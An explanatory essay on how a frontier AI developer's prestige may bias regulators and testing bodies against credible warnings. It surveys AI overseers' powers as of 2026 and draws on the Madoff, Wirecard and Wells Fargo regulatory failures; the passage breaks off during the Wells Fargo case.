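# How developer prestige can lead AI safety overseers to discount credible warnings

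## What does it mean for an overseer to defer to a prestigious developer?

A frontier AI developer, or lab, is a company that trains the most capable AI models. Overseers are the regulators, prosecutors, government institutes and private testing organisations that check these companies from outside. No overseer can watch everything, so much of the work begins with a warning from someone such as an employee, a rival or an academic researcher. The overseer then has to decide how far to believe the warning, and the company's prestige can distort that decision. A company has prestige when people hold it in high regard, whether or not anyone has checked the subject of the warning.

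Suppose an agency receives letters from former employees of two companies. Each employee alleges that the company's latest safety report presents test results as results for the released model, when staff had actually tested an earlier version, before a last round of training. Each letter gives the dates and the names of the log files, and the two are identical except for the company. One company is a start-up that nobody at the agency knows. The other is a developer whose papers the agency's own scientists cite and whose chief executive advises ministers. The official handling the letters demands the start-up's logs. For the famous developer, the official telephones a contact there, hears that the employee misunderstood the process, and closes the file.

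Both letters are credible warnings, meaning they make specific claims that someone could check. Their credibility depends on what the agency knew when the letter arrived, not on how things turned out. The difference in treatment is reputational deference, which means letting a target's standing give its account more weight, or a warning against it less, than the evidence supports. Much of the psychology behind it is called the halo effect, the tendency to let one good impression raise one's judgement of unrelated qualities. An official who admires a lab's mathematical results may assume that the lab also reports its accidents honestly, though the results are little evidence of that. Experimenters have tested the effect by putting famous and obscure names on the same piece of work.

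### Track records, capture and incompetence

The awkward words in the definition are "than the evidence supports", because a company's past is evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, gives a way to separate fair use of a track record from deference:

*odds of a problem after the warning = odds before the warning × likelihood ratio*

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely such a warning is if the problem is real than if it is not. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an official thinks 5% of unknown start-ups misdescribe their tests, but only 1% of companies with a long clean record do, and that a letter this detailed is 20 times more likely if the charge is true. After the letter, the probability that the charge is true is about 51% for the start-up and about 17% for the company with the record. The official has not deferred to the second company by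 taking its record into account, and 17% is still clearly high enough to justify asking for the logs. The official does defer if they decide that a company like that would never misdescribe its tests, and so treat the same letter as only twice as likely if the charge is true. The probability then falls to about 2%, and closing the file seems safe.

Famous companies probably attract more baseless complaints, which is a fair reason to discount a vague one. It is a much weaker reason to discount a letter that names log files, since few people with baseless complaints could do that. The strength of a clean record as evidence also depends on the checks behind it, so five years without a scandal are weak evidence if every reviewer in those years relied on summaries that the company wrote.

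Deference differs from regulatory capture, in which an overseer serves the interests of the companies it oversees because of money, careers, dependence or shared outlook. A captured overseer would go easy on an obscure company that hires its retiring staff, whereas a deferential official may have nothing to gain from favoring a famous one. Deference also differs from incompetence, since an official who cannot understand the technical evidence will mishandle both letters. In principle, swapping the names on the letters would expose deference, because the official would treat each letter according to its new name.

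In practice, an overseer's staff usually understand the activity less well than the developer's staff do, which gives them a reason to rely on the developer's reputation. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), written partly by people at Google DeepMind, describes an "inherent information deficit" between industry and government. It lists four things a government body needs before it can make good use of safety reports: secure handling of information, technical competence, the resources and authority to act, and independence. The list covers incompetence and capture well, but it could miss deference because the paper defines independence by incentives and motivation. An official with no stake in a company and every wish to be fair can still trust its explanations too much.

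### The path of a warning

A warning that an overseer takes seriously passes through six stages, though agencies name them differently and small agencies combine several. The developer's prestige could plausibly affect how the warning is handled at each stage, but whether it does in practice is an empirical question.

1. Receipt: somebody sends the warning and the overseer records it. Standing can act before anything arrives, if a potential informant expects disbelief and keeps quiet. It can also lead an official to handle the matter by a friendly call and leave no record.
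2. Triage: staff sort incoming tips into those to pursue, pass on or close. They may have minutes for each, and the name of the target is the quickest thing to read. A famous name could also help a tip here, because the case looks important.
3. Assignment: a manager decides who will look into it. If the manager expects to find nothing, a junior gets the file. Or it goes to the team that deals with the company every week, whose members know the company best and would find an accusation most awkward.
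4. Inquiry: the assigned staff gather facts. The choice that matters most is between asking the company and third-party verification, which means checking the company's claim against records or tests that the company does not control. Asking a trusted company can feel like enough.
5. Escalation: staff pass the warning to someone with more authority or expertise, who must then decide on it. A junior may want far stronger proof before telling a superior that an admired company has misled the public.
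6. Closure: the overseer ends the matter and records why. If the reason on file is that the company explained itself, the next person to warn about it meets a company with one more cleared complaint to its credit.

Small discounts at each stage add up, though no single official would look biased. If a developer's prestige cut a warning's chance of moving forward by a tenth at each of the first five stages, a warning about a famous company would be only about 59% as likely to reach a proper decision as one about an unknown company.

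### Who can compel an AI developer, and who has to ask

At the inquiry stage, the inquiry depends on whether the overseer can get the logs if the company doesn't want to hand them over. In December 2026, some overseers of frontier AI can demand records, while others see only what the developer agrees to show them.

The European Union's AI Office has the widest formal powers of the overseers described here. Since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it has been able to request information and access to models, require companies to reduce risks, impose fines, and request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's summary, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Under the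 European Commission's *Article 92*, access can include source code, and a formal alert from a scientific panel can prompt an evaluation. The Office prefers to start with what it calls a technical compliance dialogue and to use its formal powers only if that isn't enough. This is sensible when the problem is a misunderstanding, but it also means that the Office normally hears a company's explanation before anyone outside the company tests it.

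Several US states can compel disclosure. The Paypers, a trade publication, summarised the main laws in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York will require incident reports within 72 hours from 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, can demand documents and testimony when it suspects unfair or deceptive practices. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) that the agency had served such demands on both companies.

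Federal testing of models is formally voluntary. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, invites developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. It expressly states that it does not authorise a licensing requirement. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models qualify. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this arrangement because one official both sets and applies the standard, and no outside expert is in a position to catch errors. Outsiders know little about how the programme runs. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported in August that only participating companies would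 receive the details, and The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration declined to produce key documents about the programme in November.

How voluntary the programme is in practice is debatable. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market (they have since returned), and later in June OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the administration's steps together amount to licensing, though it concedes that no single step does. The episode shows that a famous name does not always shield a lab from Washington. But it is poor evidence about how officials treat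 warnings from outsiders, because public concern over the Anthropic models began when the company itself announced in April that its Mythos model was capable of hacking, and by June the administration was already in a legal fight with the company over other matters.

The UK AI Security Institute tests models before release and has found dozens of vulnerabilities. But *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) said in mid-November that the institute has no legal power to make companies share models and relies on their goodwill. That may change. In October, the government proposed a clause in a cyber security bill that would let it inspect AI companies and test their systems (Smith, 2026, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*). A month later, *Guardrails for growth* (House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee,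 2026) still listed statutory access to models and independent verification of safety claims among the gaps in British law.

Private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research test models and review developers' safety claims, but have no legal power over the developers. Some now work inside the companies as embedded evaluators, with access close to an employee's, but on terms the developer agreed to. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names both organisations and lets them publish independently, but OpenAI keeps the right to redact confidential information and request delays.

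Deference to prestige is harder to recognise when an overseer needs the developer's consent to examine its models. An institute that needs access to next month's model has a practical reason to accept a doubtful explanation today. Accepting it for that reason is closer to regulatory capture than to deference to prestige, but an outside observer would see the institute close the inquiry in either case.

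### Where the comparison with fraud gives out

Much of the detailed evidence on overseers who set aside good warnings comes from financial fraud, above all from the case of Bernard Madoff, whom the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) failed to catch despite six substantive complaints. A fraudster knows the fact he is hiding, and if a fund made a trade, the other party has a record of it. But a developer who says that a model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon may sincerely believe it and be wrong, and no bank or exchange has a record that would settle the question.

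Testing the model is the nearest substitute, but it has its own problems. In Frazier, Knight and Patja's *Christina Knight on AI Safety Institutes and Testing Frontier AI Models* (2025), a podcast interview, Christina Knight, a former adviser at the US AI Safety Institute, explained that if the answers to a test leak into a model's training data, the model can score almost perfectly and then do badly on new questions of nearly the same kind. She also argued that testing a general model cannot guarantee safety in use, because safety depends on who is using it and for what. An overseer who dismisses a warning about a model's dangers may therefore be deferring to the developer or making a defensible judgment on thin evidence. Even the outcome may not show which, because a small risk of disaster can be real even if the disaster never happens.

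So the lessons of fraud apply best to warnings about a company's conduct, such as whether it ran the tests it described, when it learned of an incident, and what it told the authorities. The letter about the log files is one such warning. The lessons apply much less well to warnings about what a model might do, because the developer often knows more about that than anyone else, and some trust in its technical judgement is reasonable.

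Overseers also differ in legal power. The SEC could demand records from the firms it oversaw, so its decisions not to do so need explaining. The UK institute or METR may fail to check a claim because the company refused, so their inaction is weaker evidence of deference.

Finally, labs publicise some of their own dangers, as Anthropic did with Mythos, whereas a fraudster has every reason not to. An overseer can fairly count this candour in a developer's favour when judging the risks it discloses. But the developer may be less frank about other risks, and admiration for its openness may stop an official from asking about them.

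## Why did the SEC not catch Madoff after six substantive complaints?

Bernard Madoff had been a respected figure on Wall Street for decades when he confessed to fraud in December 2008. According to *The Madoff Case*, an online history, he founded his brokerage in 1960 with $5,000 of savings, later chaired the Nasdaq stock market, and sat on SEC advisory committees. His firm had a large and genuine market-making business, which stood ready to buy and sell shares and earned the small gap between the two prices. On a separate floor, Madoff also managed clients' money through a Ponzi scheme, in which the operator pays older investors with newer investors' money. Klock's law review article *Lessons Learned from Bernard Madoff* notes that prosecutors put the scheme's size at up to $65 billion.

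Most of the public evidence on the SEC's role comes from H. David Kotz, then its inspector general, or internal watchdog. His office searched about 3.7 million emails and questioned 122 people. He told senators in *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (2009) that the SEC had received six substantive complaints between 1992 and 2008 and knew of two sceptical press articles, yet never competently investigated whether Madoff was running a Ponzi scheme. He concluded that a competent investigation at any time from June 1992 could have uncovered the fraud.

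### Trades too large to hide

Madoff said he used a "split-strike conversion", which meant buying a basket of large American shares and limiting the risk with options. He claimed to buy put options, which give their owner the right to sell at a fixed price and so protect against a fall. He also claimed to sell call options, which give the buyer the right to buy from him at a fixed higher price. Suppose the shares stand at 100, the puts let him sell at 98, and the calls oblige him to sell at 102 if the buyer chooses. Leaving aside the cost of the options, he can lose or gain at most 2%, however far the market moves. Within those limits, his gains and losses match those of the shares.

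A fund that really used this strategy would have ordinary losing months, and its results would loosely follow the market. Madoff reported steady gains year after year, and a hedge fund manager who complained in 2003 could find no correlation with the market over ten years. Madoff claimed a gift for timing, and moving into cash before every fall could in theory produce such a record, but it could not explain the missing options.

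The hedge fund manager estimated that Madoff's strategy needed $8–10 billion of options, and trades of that size on an exchange would appear in its published volume. "You must see the volume, but unfortunately, you don't," the manager wrote in a complaint that the SEC Office of Inspector General (2009) later read to a witness under oath. In emails that SEC examiners found in 2004, employees of another investment firm, who were worried about their own money with Madoff, considered whether he was instead trading privately with banks or other large dealers. They thought it inconceivable that he could find anyone to take the other side of those trades.

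Harry Markopolos, an analyst at a Boston investment firm, reached the same view much earlier. In late 1999, his employer asked him to work out how Madoff's strategy made money. He wrote in *Timeline of Harry Markopolos' Investigation of Madoff Investment Scheme* that he needed only four hours of research to prove mathematically that it was fraudulent. Other private firms, which had no power to demand Madoff's records, also decided against investing. Some suspected a different offence, but they could see that Madoff's story didn't make sense.

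### Where each warning stopped

The SEC's examiners inspect firms' books, and its enforcement lawyers investigate suspected offences. The warnings about Madoff led to three examinations and two enforcement investigations. The table shows the stage, from receipt to closure, at which the SEC failed to pursue each warning.

| Warning | What the SEC did | Where it lost the warning |
|---|---|---|
| 1992: a company that places all its money with Madoff offers "100%" safe investments | Investigated the company and briefly examined Madoff | Inquiry: examiners got the key records from Madoff |
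| 2000 and 2001: Markopolos sends two versions of his analysis | Opened no examination or investigation | Triage |
| 2001: articles in *MAR/Hedge* and *Barron's* question the steady returns | Left them unassessed until other warnings arrived | Receipt |
| May 2003: a hedge fund manager doubts that the options trades exist | Opened an examination from Washington more than six months later | Assignment: the case went to specialists in a different offence |
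| April 2004: examiners find another firm's emails about Madoff | Opened an examination from New York eight months after that | Assignment, then inquiry |
| October 2005: Markopolos sends a longer analysis | Opened an enforcement investigation in New York | Inquiry |
| October 2005: an anonymous investor who has withdrawn over $5 million suspects a massive scheme | Opened nothing new | Triage |
| December 2006: a "concerned citizen" alleges that Madoff mixed a client's assets with his firm's, and adds in March 2008 that he keeps two sets of records | Opened nothing new | Triage |

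Some warnings failed for reasons other than disbelief. The director of the examinations office (OCIE) apparently thought the *Barron's* article was reason enough to examine Madoff, according to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009), which FTI consultants wrote for Kotz. But the office had no formal way of turning a news story into an examination, and none followed.

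No one at the SEC considered the warnings together either, as Kotz told the Senate Banking Committee in *Oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission's Failure* (2010). Doing so matters a great deal when officials would hardly ever suspect the target. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an official puts the chance that a man like Madoff is running a Ponzi scheme at 1 in 1,000, and that each of three independent complaints is ten times as likely if he is. One complaint should raise the official's estimate to about 1%, and all three should raise it to about 50%. The real complaints were probably not fully independent, since some of the writers may have read the same articles, but the SEC's staff mostly didn't consider whether they were.

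### The accountants and their broker

In 1992 the SEC came upon two little-known Florida accountants, Frank Avellino and Michael Bienes, who had raised $440 million from the public by promising risk-free returns of 13.5% to 20% a year. The SEC suspected a Ponzi scheme, but the accountants explained that they handed the money to Madoff. The SEC shut their business down and made sure customers got refunds. Madoff produced the $440 million almost at once, and Klock stresses that nobody asked him where it had come from. If he was running a larger Ponzi scheme, he could have taken the money from other clients.

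The examiners who visited Madoff in 1992 looked at records from the Depository Trust Company (DTC), the central institution that records which firm holds which shares, but they got those records from Madoff. Kotz believed that if they had gone to DTC itself, there would have been an "excellent chance" of exposing the fraud that year. This assumes that the fraud was already under way, for which his office had some evidence.

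This episode is the closest thing in the Madoff record to a test of whether reputation affected the SEC's response. The money and the returns were the same, but the SEC investigated the obscure accountants and left the famous broker largely alone. *Inspector General Concludes Madoff Investigation Bungled*, a summary of the findings by the law firm Cooley, mentions Madoff's reputation as a possible reason that the inexperienced team didn't look into his operations. But the cases also differed in other important ways. The accountants had visibly broken the law by selling unregistered securities, and Madoff's ability to repay $440 million on demand made him look unlikely to be running a Ponzi scheme.

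### Two examinations in search of front-running

The hedge fund manager who complained in 2003 also had a good reputation. Examiners knew the manager's firm, had recently inspected it, and considered the manager highly credible. Yet the SEC did not act on the complaint for more than six months. The SEC Office of Inspector General found that nobody had taken responsibility for it and that the examinations office had no formal procedure for handling tips. The SEC began rebuilding its tip system after the scandal.

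An official who logged complaints for one part of the office told the SEC Office of Inspector General that he received only two or three a month, so a flood of complaints seems unlikely to explain the failure. His log had no entry for this complaint, although a colleague believed she had discussed it with him. He supposed that she had sent it to the group overseeing brokers and exchanges, because Madoff was then registered as a broker, not an investment adviser.

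That group specialised in front-running, in which a broker who knows that a customer is about to place a large order trades first to profit from it. The hedge fund manager hadn't mentioned front-running, but in December 2003 the enforcement division passed on a separate tip that did, and the group planned its examination around it. Front-running was reasonable to suspect, since a large market-maker like Madoff could use advance knowledge of customers' orders to make steady profits. But he could only be front-running if his trades were real. In January 2004 an SEC manager telephoned the complainant's firm and discussed whether Madoff was carrying out his strategy at all, yet the group didn't change its plan. Some of the examiners never saw the complaint.

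The plan did include a request for independent trading data from the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), the brokerage industry's regulator. Staff drafted the letter but never sent it because they thought the data would take too long to review. An expert working for Kotz concluded that the reply would have provided the information needed to reveal the fraud. Kotz also told the Senate Banking Committee that there would have been very little to review, since Madoff wasn't making the trades. Staff would have learned a good deal from the size of the reply alone. Their estimate of the workload assumed that the trades were real, which the complaint disputed.

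In New York, managers delayed their own examination for months to assign an examiner who supposedly understood options, but they didn't ask other SEC offices to lend them one. The team wrote no plan, and one examiner recalled reading only "snippets" of the emails that had prompted the examination. Like their colleagues in Washington, the New York examiners looked for front-running. They also looked for cherry-picking, which means giving the winning trades to favoured accounts. They never contacted the firm whose employees had written the emails. The SEC Office of Inspector General found that they didn't contact Madoff's clients either, partly because they believed they might face legal liability if they approached the feeder funds, which collected investors' money and passed it to Madoff. Several of those clients were registered with the SEC and had to show it their books.

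During the New York examination, an assistant director did send one request to an outside party, a financial institution that Madoff said he used to clear his trades. The request asked for details of trading on behalf of certain feeder funds. The institution replied that Madoff's account showed no activity in the period. This was a very direct sign of invented trades, but the assistant director decided that the reply needed no follow-up. The examiners later testified that they had never seen the reply.

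For months, the SEC's Washington and New York examination teams didn't know about each other. The Washington team hadn't entered its examination in the SEC's tracking system, so the New York team learned of it from Madoff in May 2005. Kotz told the Senate Banking Committee that the examiners had been ready to confront Madoff with inconsistencies when he told them he had already given the material to their colleagues. They were embarrassed and found it hard to press a man who seemed to know more about the SEC's work than they did. The Washington team then sent New York its papers without explaining what it had concluded or left open. Both examinations ended with many questions unresolved.

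### Markopolos in Boston and New York

Markopolos first sent the SEC's Boston office an eight-page document in May 2000. He sent an expanded version in 2001, in March according to the inspector general and in October according to Markopolos. In October 2005 he sent "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", which listed about 30 red flags and gave two possible explanations for them. He rated a Ponzi scheme "highly likely" and front-running unlikely.

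The complaint was about as credible as a warning from outside Madoff's firm could be. Kotz's staff asked many people at the SEC whether they often saw complaints like it, and nearly all of them called it very unusual. The Boston office understood the analysis and wanted an investigation. But Madoff was in New York, and SEC managers were worried about offices hoarding cases, so Boston passed the complaint to the New York office. The head of the Boston office emailed the head of the New York office to say that it was significant, and a few weeks later Boston checked that someone had the case. Kotz told the Senate Banking Committee that if Boston had kept the case, its staff would probably have uncovered the fraud. That is conjecture, but it is consistent with how well they had understood the complaint.

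The New York enforcement staff were sceptical of Markopolos almost immediately. They discounted him because he wasn't an insider, and because he had mentioned a bounty, which they took to mean he was only after money. Being an outsider was a poor reason to discount him, because his case rested largely on facts the staff could check without trusting him, such as the volume of options. Kotz asked the staff what more Markopolos could have given them, short of a confession from Madoff.

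The bounty was a worse reason to discount Markopolos. He might have been able to claim one if Madoff was front-running, but not if Madoff was running a Ponzi scheme. Someone writing for the reward would have pushed front-running. Markopolos argued that it was a Ponzi scheme, so a careful reader should have counted the bounty slightly in his favour. The staff also turned down his offers of further evidence.

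The New York staff could distrust an informant without deferring to his target, and they might have treated an outsider's complaint about an unknown fund the same way. But they had to choose between two accounts, so any doubt about Markopolos helped Madoff. Drawing on Kotz's report, Senator Richard Shelby told the Senate Banking Committee that Madoff had received more deference than the people who spotted his fraud, even though he kept misleading the SEC.

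The investigation that followed was mostly about whether Madoff should register as an investment adviser and whether the hedge funds that invested with him had disclosed enough to their own clients. The staff quickly caught him in lies. When they asked about his remarkable timing, he credited a gut feel for the market that he had acquired on the trading floor. Kotz said they accepted this because they didn't understand how unusual his returns were.

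The SEC staff asked the NASD whether Madoff had held any options on a particular date, and the NASD said he had held none. This wasn't conclusive, since Madoff claimed to trade his options in Europe. The natural next step was to ask his supposed European trading partners. The staff drafted a letter to them but decided not to send it. They also didn't consult the SEC's own Office of International Affairs.

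The SEC had the legal power to check Madoff's trades. It oversaw the NASD, and Kotz's staff later got records from DTC without difficulty. They compared the records with client statements for the day Madoff testified to the SEC, and saw at once that he wasn't trading anywhere near the volume he claimed. Kotz agreed with senators that a single letter or phone call would have exposed him. The consultants were a little more cautious in their report for the SEC Office of Inspector General. They wrote that such a comparison would have raised a significant red flag, and that further inquiry would then likely have uncovered the Ponzi scheme, or at least the fictitious trades.

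### How much of this was Madoff's reputation?

Kotz told the Senate Banking Committee that Madoff's very good reputation "played a part", because no one really believed he could be running a Ponzi scheme. He found that Madoff used his stature to impress junior examiners. They sat with him for hours a day, often without a supervisor, while he dropped names and told them he had been on the shortlist to chair the SEC. When they asked for documents he didn't want to hand over, he became aggressive, and their superiors gave them too little support. According to Cooley, a senior examiner in Washington reminded a junior colleague that Madoff was "a very well-connected, powerful, person".

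Cooley also reports that the enforcement staff doubted the complaints because Madoff didn't fit the "profile" of someone who runs a Ponzi scheme. This is probably the clearest example of reputational deference in the case. The staff could fairly start by assuming that a former Nasdaq chairman was unlikely to be a swindler, but they should have considered it more likely after reading Markopolos's analysis, catching Madoff lying, and hearing from the NASD that he held no options.

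Yet many of the causes Kotz found would have helped an obscure fraudster just as much. Nobody on the enforcement team had investigated a Ponzi scheme, and they didn't ask colleagues who had. According to Klock, the lead on a New York investigation that began in 2005 was a recent law graduate with nineteen months at the SEC who had never led an investigation. The examiners mostly knew about brokers and had little experience of verifying investment returns. Both teams discovered that Madoff's little-known money-management business earned far more than his famous market-making one, but no examiner found this concerning.

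Supervisors made matters worse by limiting the examinations. They cared about how many the office finished in a year, Kotz said, and when examiners at Madoff's firm wanted to continue, their supervisor told them that time was up. Senior staff also ruled some lines of questioning out of scope. The complaints stayed with junior and mid-level officials, and the SEC's commissioners never heard about Markopolos. More money would have helped in some places, since one examination lost its branch chief to promotion and never got a replacement. But Kotz pointed out that the SEC had spent years on Madoff, and that many of the junior staff had worked very hard at the wrong tasks.

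Kotz had expected to find corruption, but he found no evidence that financial or other improper connections had influenced the staff, or that senior officials had interfered. One SEC official had a relationship with Madoff's niece and later married her, but Kotz found no evidence that this had affected the examinations. When his office asked the main participants whether they had feared for their careers, they said no. People may be reluctant to admit this fear, but Kotz added that some enforcement lawyers would have liked to bring a case against somebody like Madoff. So regulatory capture, at least in its cruder forms, looks like a poor explanation.

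Fear of Madoff may have had more effect on people outside the SEC. Some who had privately concluded that something was wrong told Kotz's office they were nervous about coming forward. Even in 2009, with Madoff in prison, several called to make sure the report didn't name them. Their silence can't explain the SEC's failure, though, because the agency already had enough complaints to act on.

The Boston staff presumably knew who Madoff was as well as their New York colleagues did, yet they believed the complaint. The private firms that turned him down also knew his name. Both groups could follow the evidence, which suggests that Madoff's reputation did most harm where officials couldn't judge the options trades for themselves and had little else to go on. This is only an inference, and other differences could account for some of the pattern. The private firms were deciding about their own money,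 and the Boston staff never had to face Madoff in person.

The case shows that officials gave Madoff's standing more weight than it deserved, but not that they would have caught him if he had been unknown. With the same team looking for front-running and the same letters left unsent, they might well have missed him anyway. Kotz's investigation wasn't designed to test this. It began after the confession, covered one case, and didn't compare the SEC's treatment of Madoff with its handling of equally detailed complaints about unknown firms. The staff who had missed the fraud also had some reason to mention his reputation, since being fooled by a man who had fooled so many others is easier to forgive than carelessness.

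### The failed examinations as a selling point

When potential investors hesitated, Madoff told them that the SEC had examined his business, and Kotz found that this reassured people and encouraged more of them to invest. But the SEC's staff had looked for front-running and cherry-picking without proving either, and they had never verified the trades with an independent party. Investors couldn't see how little the examinations had established, and many took them as a seal of approval.

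Some investors even found the warnings reassuring. Kotz told the Senate Banking Committee about a very sophisticated hedge fund professional who had read Markopolos's complaint and was certain because of it that Madoff wasn't running a Ponzi scheme. He reasoned that the SEC had the complaint too, and could not have looked into something so detailed and missed the fraud.

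## Did other overseers of fraud fail for the same reason?

If Madoff's reputation protected him from the SEC, other admired companies should have had similar protection and obscure ones should have had less. Five cases provide a rough test. At Wirecard and Wells Fargo, officials seem to have given the company's standing too much weight. Officials who dealt with Allen Stanford and London Capital & Finance failed mostly for other reasons. Theranos was famous and had eminent backers, but a former employee's warning still led to an effective inspection.

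Overworked or poorly trained officials might believe an unknown company as readily as a prestigious one, so the best evidence of deference would be officials saying that reputation influenced them, or treating the company's critics with a suspicion they didn't apply to the company.

### Wirecard and its critics

Wirecard was a German payments company that joined the DAX, the country's main share index, in 2018. Where it had no licence to process card payments, it said partner companies in places such as Dubai and the Philippines processed them and passed on much of the income. In June 2020 it announced that €1.9 billion it had claimed to hold in trust accounts probably didn't exist. It filed for insolvency three days later.

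The *Financial Times* had been questioning Wirecard's accounts since April 2015, at first on a blog. In February 2016 a research outfit called Zatarra accused the company of fraud and money laundering. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, were betting against Wirecard, and the company blamed them for the allegations.

In Germany, a private panel called FREP examined company accounts first, and the financial regulator, BaFin, could take over if a company refused to cooperate or if BaFin had substantial doubts about the panel's work. *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020), by the European Union's securities markets authority, ESMA, is the most detailed public account of what the two bodies did.

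In September 2016, while FREP was examining Wirecard's 2014 accounts, a whistleblower emailed the panel. The group's accounts showed that payment partners owed Wirecard large sums, and that Wirecard owed merchants nearly equal sums. The whistleblower could not find matching sums in the accounts of the subsidiaries that should have held them. The claim was specific and could be checked, and the whistleblower offered to discuss it.

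A week later, a FREP committee judged the allegations "obviously unfounded". The panel never contacted the sender because it believed confidentiality rules prevented it. It told ESMA it had tested the claim by comparing Wirecard's earnings with its cash flow over three years, but the reviewers found no record of that analysis in the files. On 1 December Wirecard's chief accounting officer emailed FREP a one-page note from an outside firm that Wirecard had hired to look into the Zatarra allegations. The unsigned note said the work was still under way but had found no wrongdoing so far. FREP closed its examination the same day.

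FREP's closing report added that analysts and others in the market saw no sign of fraud either. This looks like deference, since most analysts were relying on the accounts that the whistleblower had challenged. But FREP also had a better reason for confidence, because Wirecard's auditor, EY, had its own forensic specialists examine the Zatarra allegations and then approved the 2015 accounts. ESMA criticised the panel for too little professional scepticism, a failing that could also have helped an obscure company.

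BaFin did not especially trust Wirecard at this stage. In April 2016 it asked FREP to add the company to the group from which FREP picked higher-risk accounts to examine. In February 2017, when the German business magazine *Manager Magazin* published allegations much like the whistleblower's, BaFin asked whether FREP had dealt with them. FREP asked Wirecard for more figures. Its staff reported that they still could not explain €250 million of receivables mentioned in the article, but the panel decided against a new examination and BaFin agreed. BaFin reasoned in a memo that failing to explain Wirecard's business intelligibly in the accounts did not break any accounting rule. This very narrow reading of an overseer's job would have protected any company with baffling accounts.

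Some of the failure had more ordinary causes. FREP's media committee followed five German newspapers and magazines, and BaFin's press summaries included the foreign press only in exceptional cases. BaFin also relied on FREP to spot allegations about accounting, while confidentiality rules limited what the two could tell each other. Germany has since abolished the arrangement and given the whole job to BaFin, according to IEU Monitoring (2024).

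### BaFin turns on the short sellers

The evidence of deference is stronger for 2019. On 30 January the *Financial Times* reported that a Wirecard executive in Singapore was suspected of using forged contracts. Two days later, BaFin began investigating whether short sellers were manipulating the market in connection with the newspaper's reports. It asked FREP to examine Wirecard's latest half-year accounts on 15 February, and on 18 February it banned short selling of Wirecard shares for two months. In April it filed a criminal complaint against market participants and two journalists.

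BaFin responded to the allegations against Wirecard, but it moved faster and more publicly against the people making or profiting from them. In March 2019 the *Financial Times* questioned whether much of the partner business existed. FREP and BaFin didn't extend the examination to that business until the end of October, after the newspaper had published further evidence. By then, FREP had decided to wait for a special investigation that Wirecard had commissioned from the accounting firm KPMG. KPMG reported in April 2020 that Wirecard could not produce the trustees' bank statements for about €1 billion. In May, BaFin concluded that it still had no substantial doubts about how FREP was conducting the examination. The banks that supposedly held the money exposed the fraud in June, when they told EY that the confirmations of Wirecard's balances were forged.

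Three opposition parties in the German parliament blamed national pride. Their draft dissent from the parliamentary inquiry, FDP, Linke and Grüne's *Entwurf Abschlussbericht 3. Untersuchungsausschuss* (2021), argues that BaFin and the Munich prosecutors believed Wirecard's story that it was the victim of hostile speculators. The prosecutors had passed BaFin an unchecked claim that *Financial Times* staff were trying to bribe a rival news agency to join their campaign against Wirecard, and that the agency wanted €6 million from Wirecard to refuse. According to the parties, the main witnesses were a convicted money launderer and Jan Marsalek, a senior Wirecard executive about whom US authorities had already sought information in a money-laundering inquiry.

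Bloomberg (2021) quoted the opposition parties blaming, among other things, "the longing for a digital national champion". The parties had a large body of evidence, including about 100 witnesses, but they also had a political interest in the answer. They published months before a federal election in which Olaf Scholz, the finance minister responsible for BaFin, was running for chancellor (Euronews, 2021). Their claim that officials accepted a far-fetched story from Wirecard is better supported than their explanation of why.

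BaFin had some reason to suspect the short sellers, because courts had convicted some market participants of insider trading or market abuse after an earlier dispute over Wirecard's 2007 accounts. But a short seller can break the law by trading on advance knowledge of an article even if the article is true, so BaFin could have investigated the trading without assuming that Wirecard was honest. The short sellers' profits also had no bearing on whether the contracts in Singapore were genuine.

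ESMA's review is of little help here because it covered the supervision of accounts, not the short-selling ban. ESMA was also poorly placed to judge the ban because it had given it a positive opinion in 2019. The reviewers saw no concrete evidence that the finance ministry had steered BaFin, but they thought BaFin's frequent and detailed reports to the ministry created a risk of political influence. They were also concerned that some of BaFin's market-abuse staff had traded in Wirecard securities.

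The reviewers found that both bodies had enough staff with the right skills for the Wirecard work. This complicates the inference from Madoff that reputation does most harm when officials can't judge the evidence. FREP's accountants understood balance sheets but still accepted weak assurances. But FREP had less power than the SEC because it depended on the company's cooperation, and ESMA doubted that either German body could demand enough information from auditors and other outsiders to substantiate a suspicion of fraud.

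### Wells Fargo's "historically solid reputation"

Officials who oversaw Wells Fargo, a large American bank, themselves said that its reputation had affected their judgement. The bank pressed its branch staff to sell each household eight financial products, and some staff met their targets by opening accounts that customers hadn't asked for. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal agency that supervises national banks, had a team of examiners assigned to Wells Fargo who saw reports from the bank's internal ethics hotline, where complaints about sales were the largest category.

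In January 2010, examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) asked the head of Wells Fargo's retail division about some 700 whistleblower complaints that employees were gaming the sales incentives. She answered that the bank's culture encouraged valid complaints, which it then investigated and dealt with. The OCC's *Lessons Learned Review of Supervision of Sales Practices at Wells Fargo* (2017) found no evidence that the examiners asked the bank for an analysis of the problem or looked for its cause.

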